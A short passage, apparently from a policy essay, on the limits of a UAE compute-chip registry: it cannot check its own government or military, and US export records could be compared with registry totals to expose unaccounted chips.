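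A national regulator cannot stop its own government from hiding chips. The IAEA checks FANR's reports, but a compute regulator would have no outside inspector. It would also have trouble with the armed forces, which can now buy advanced American chips without a licence and would probably ask for an exemption from the registry. The best outside check available would be a comparison between US export records and the registry's totals. If American companies had shipped 400,000 chips to the UAE and the registry listed 370,000, Emirati officials would have to account for the other 30,000.
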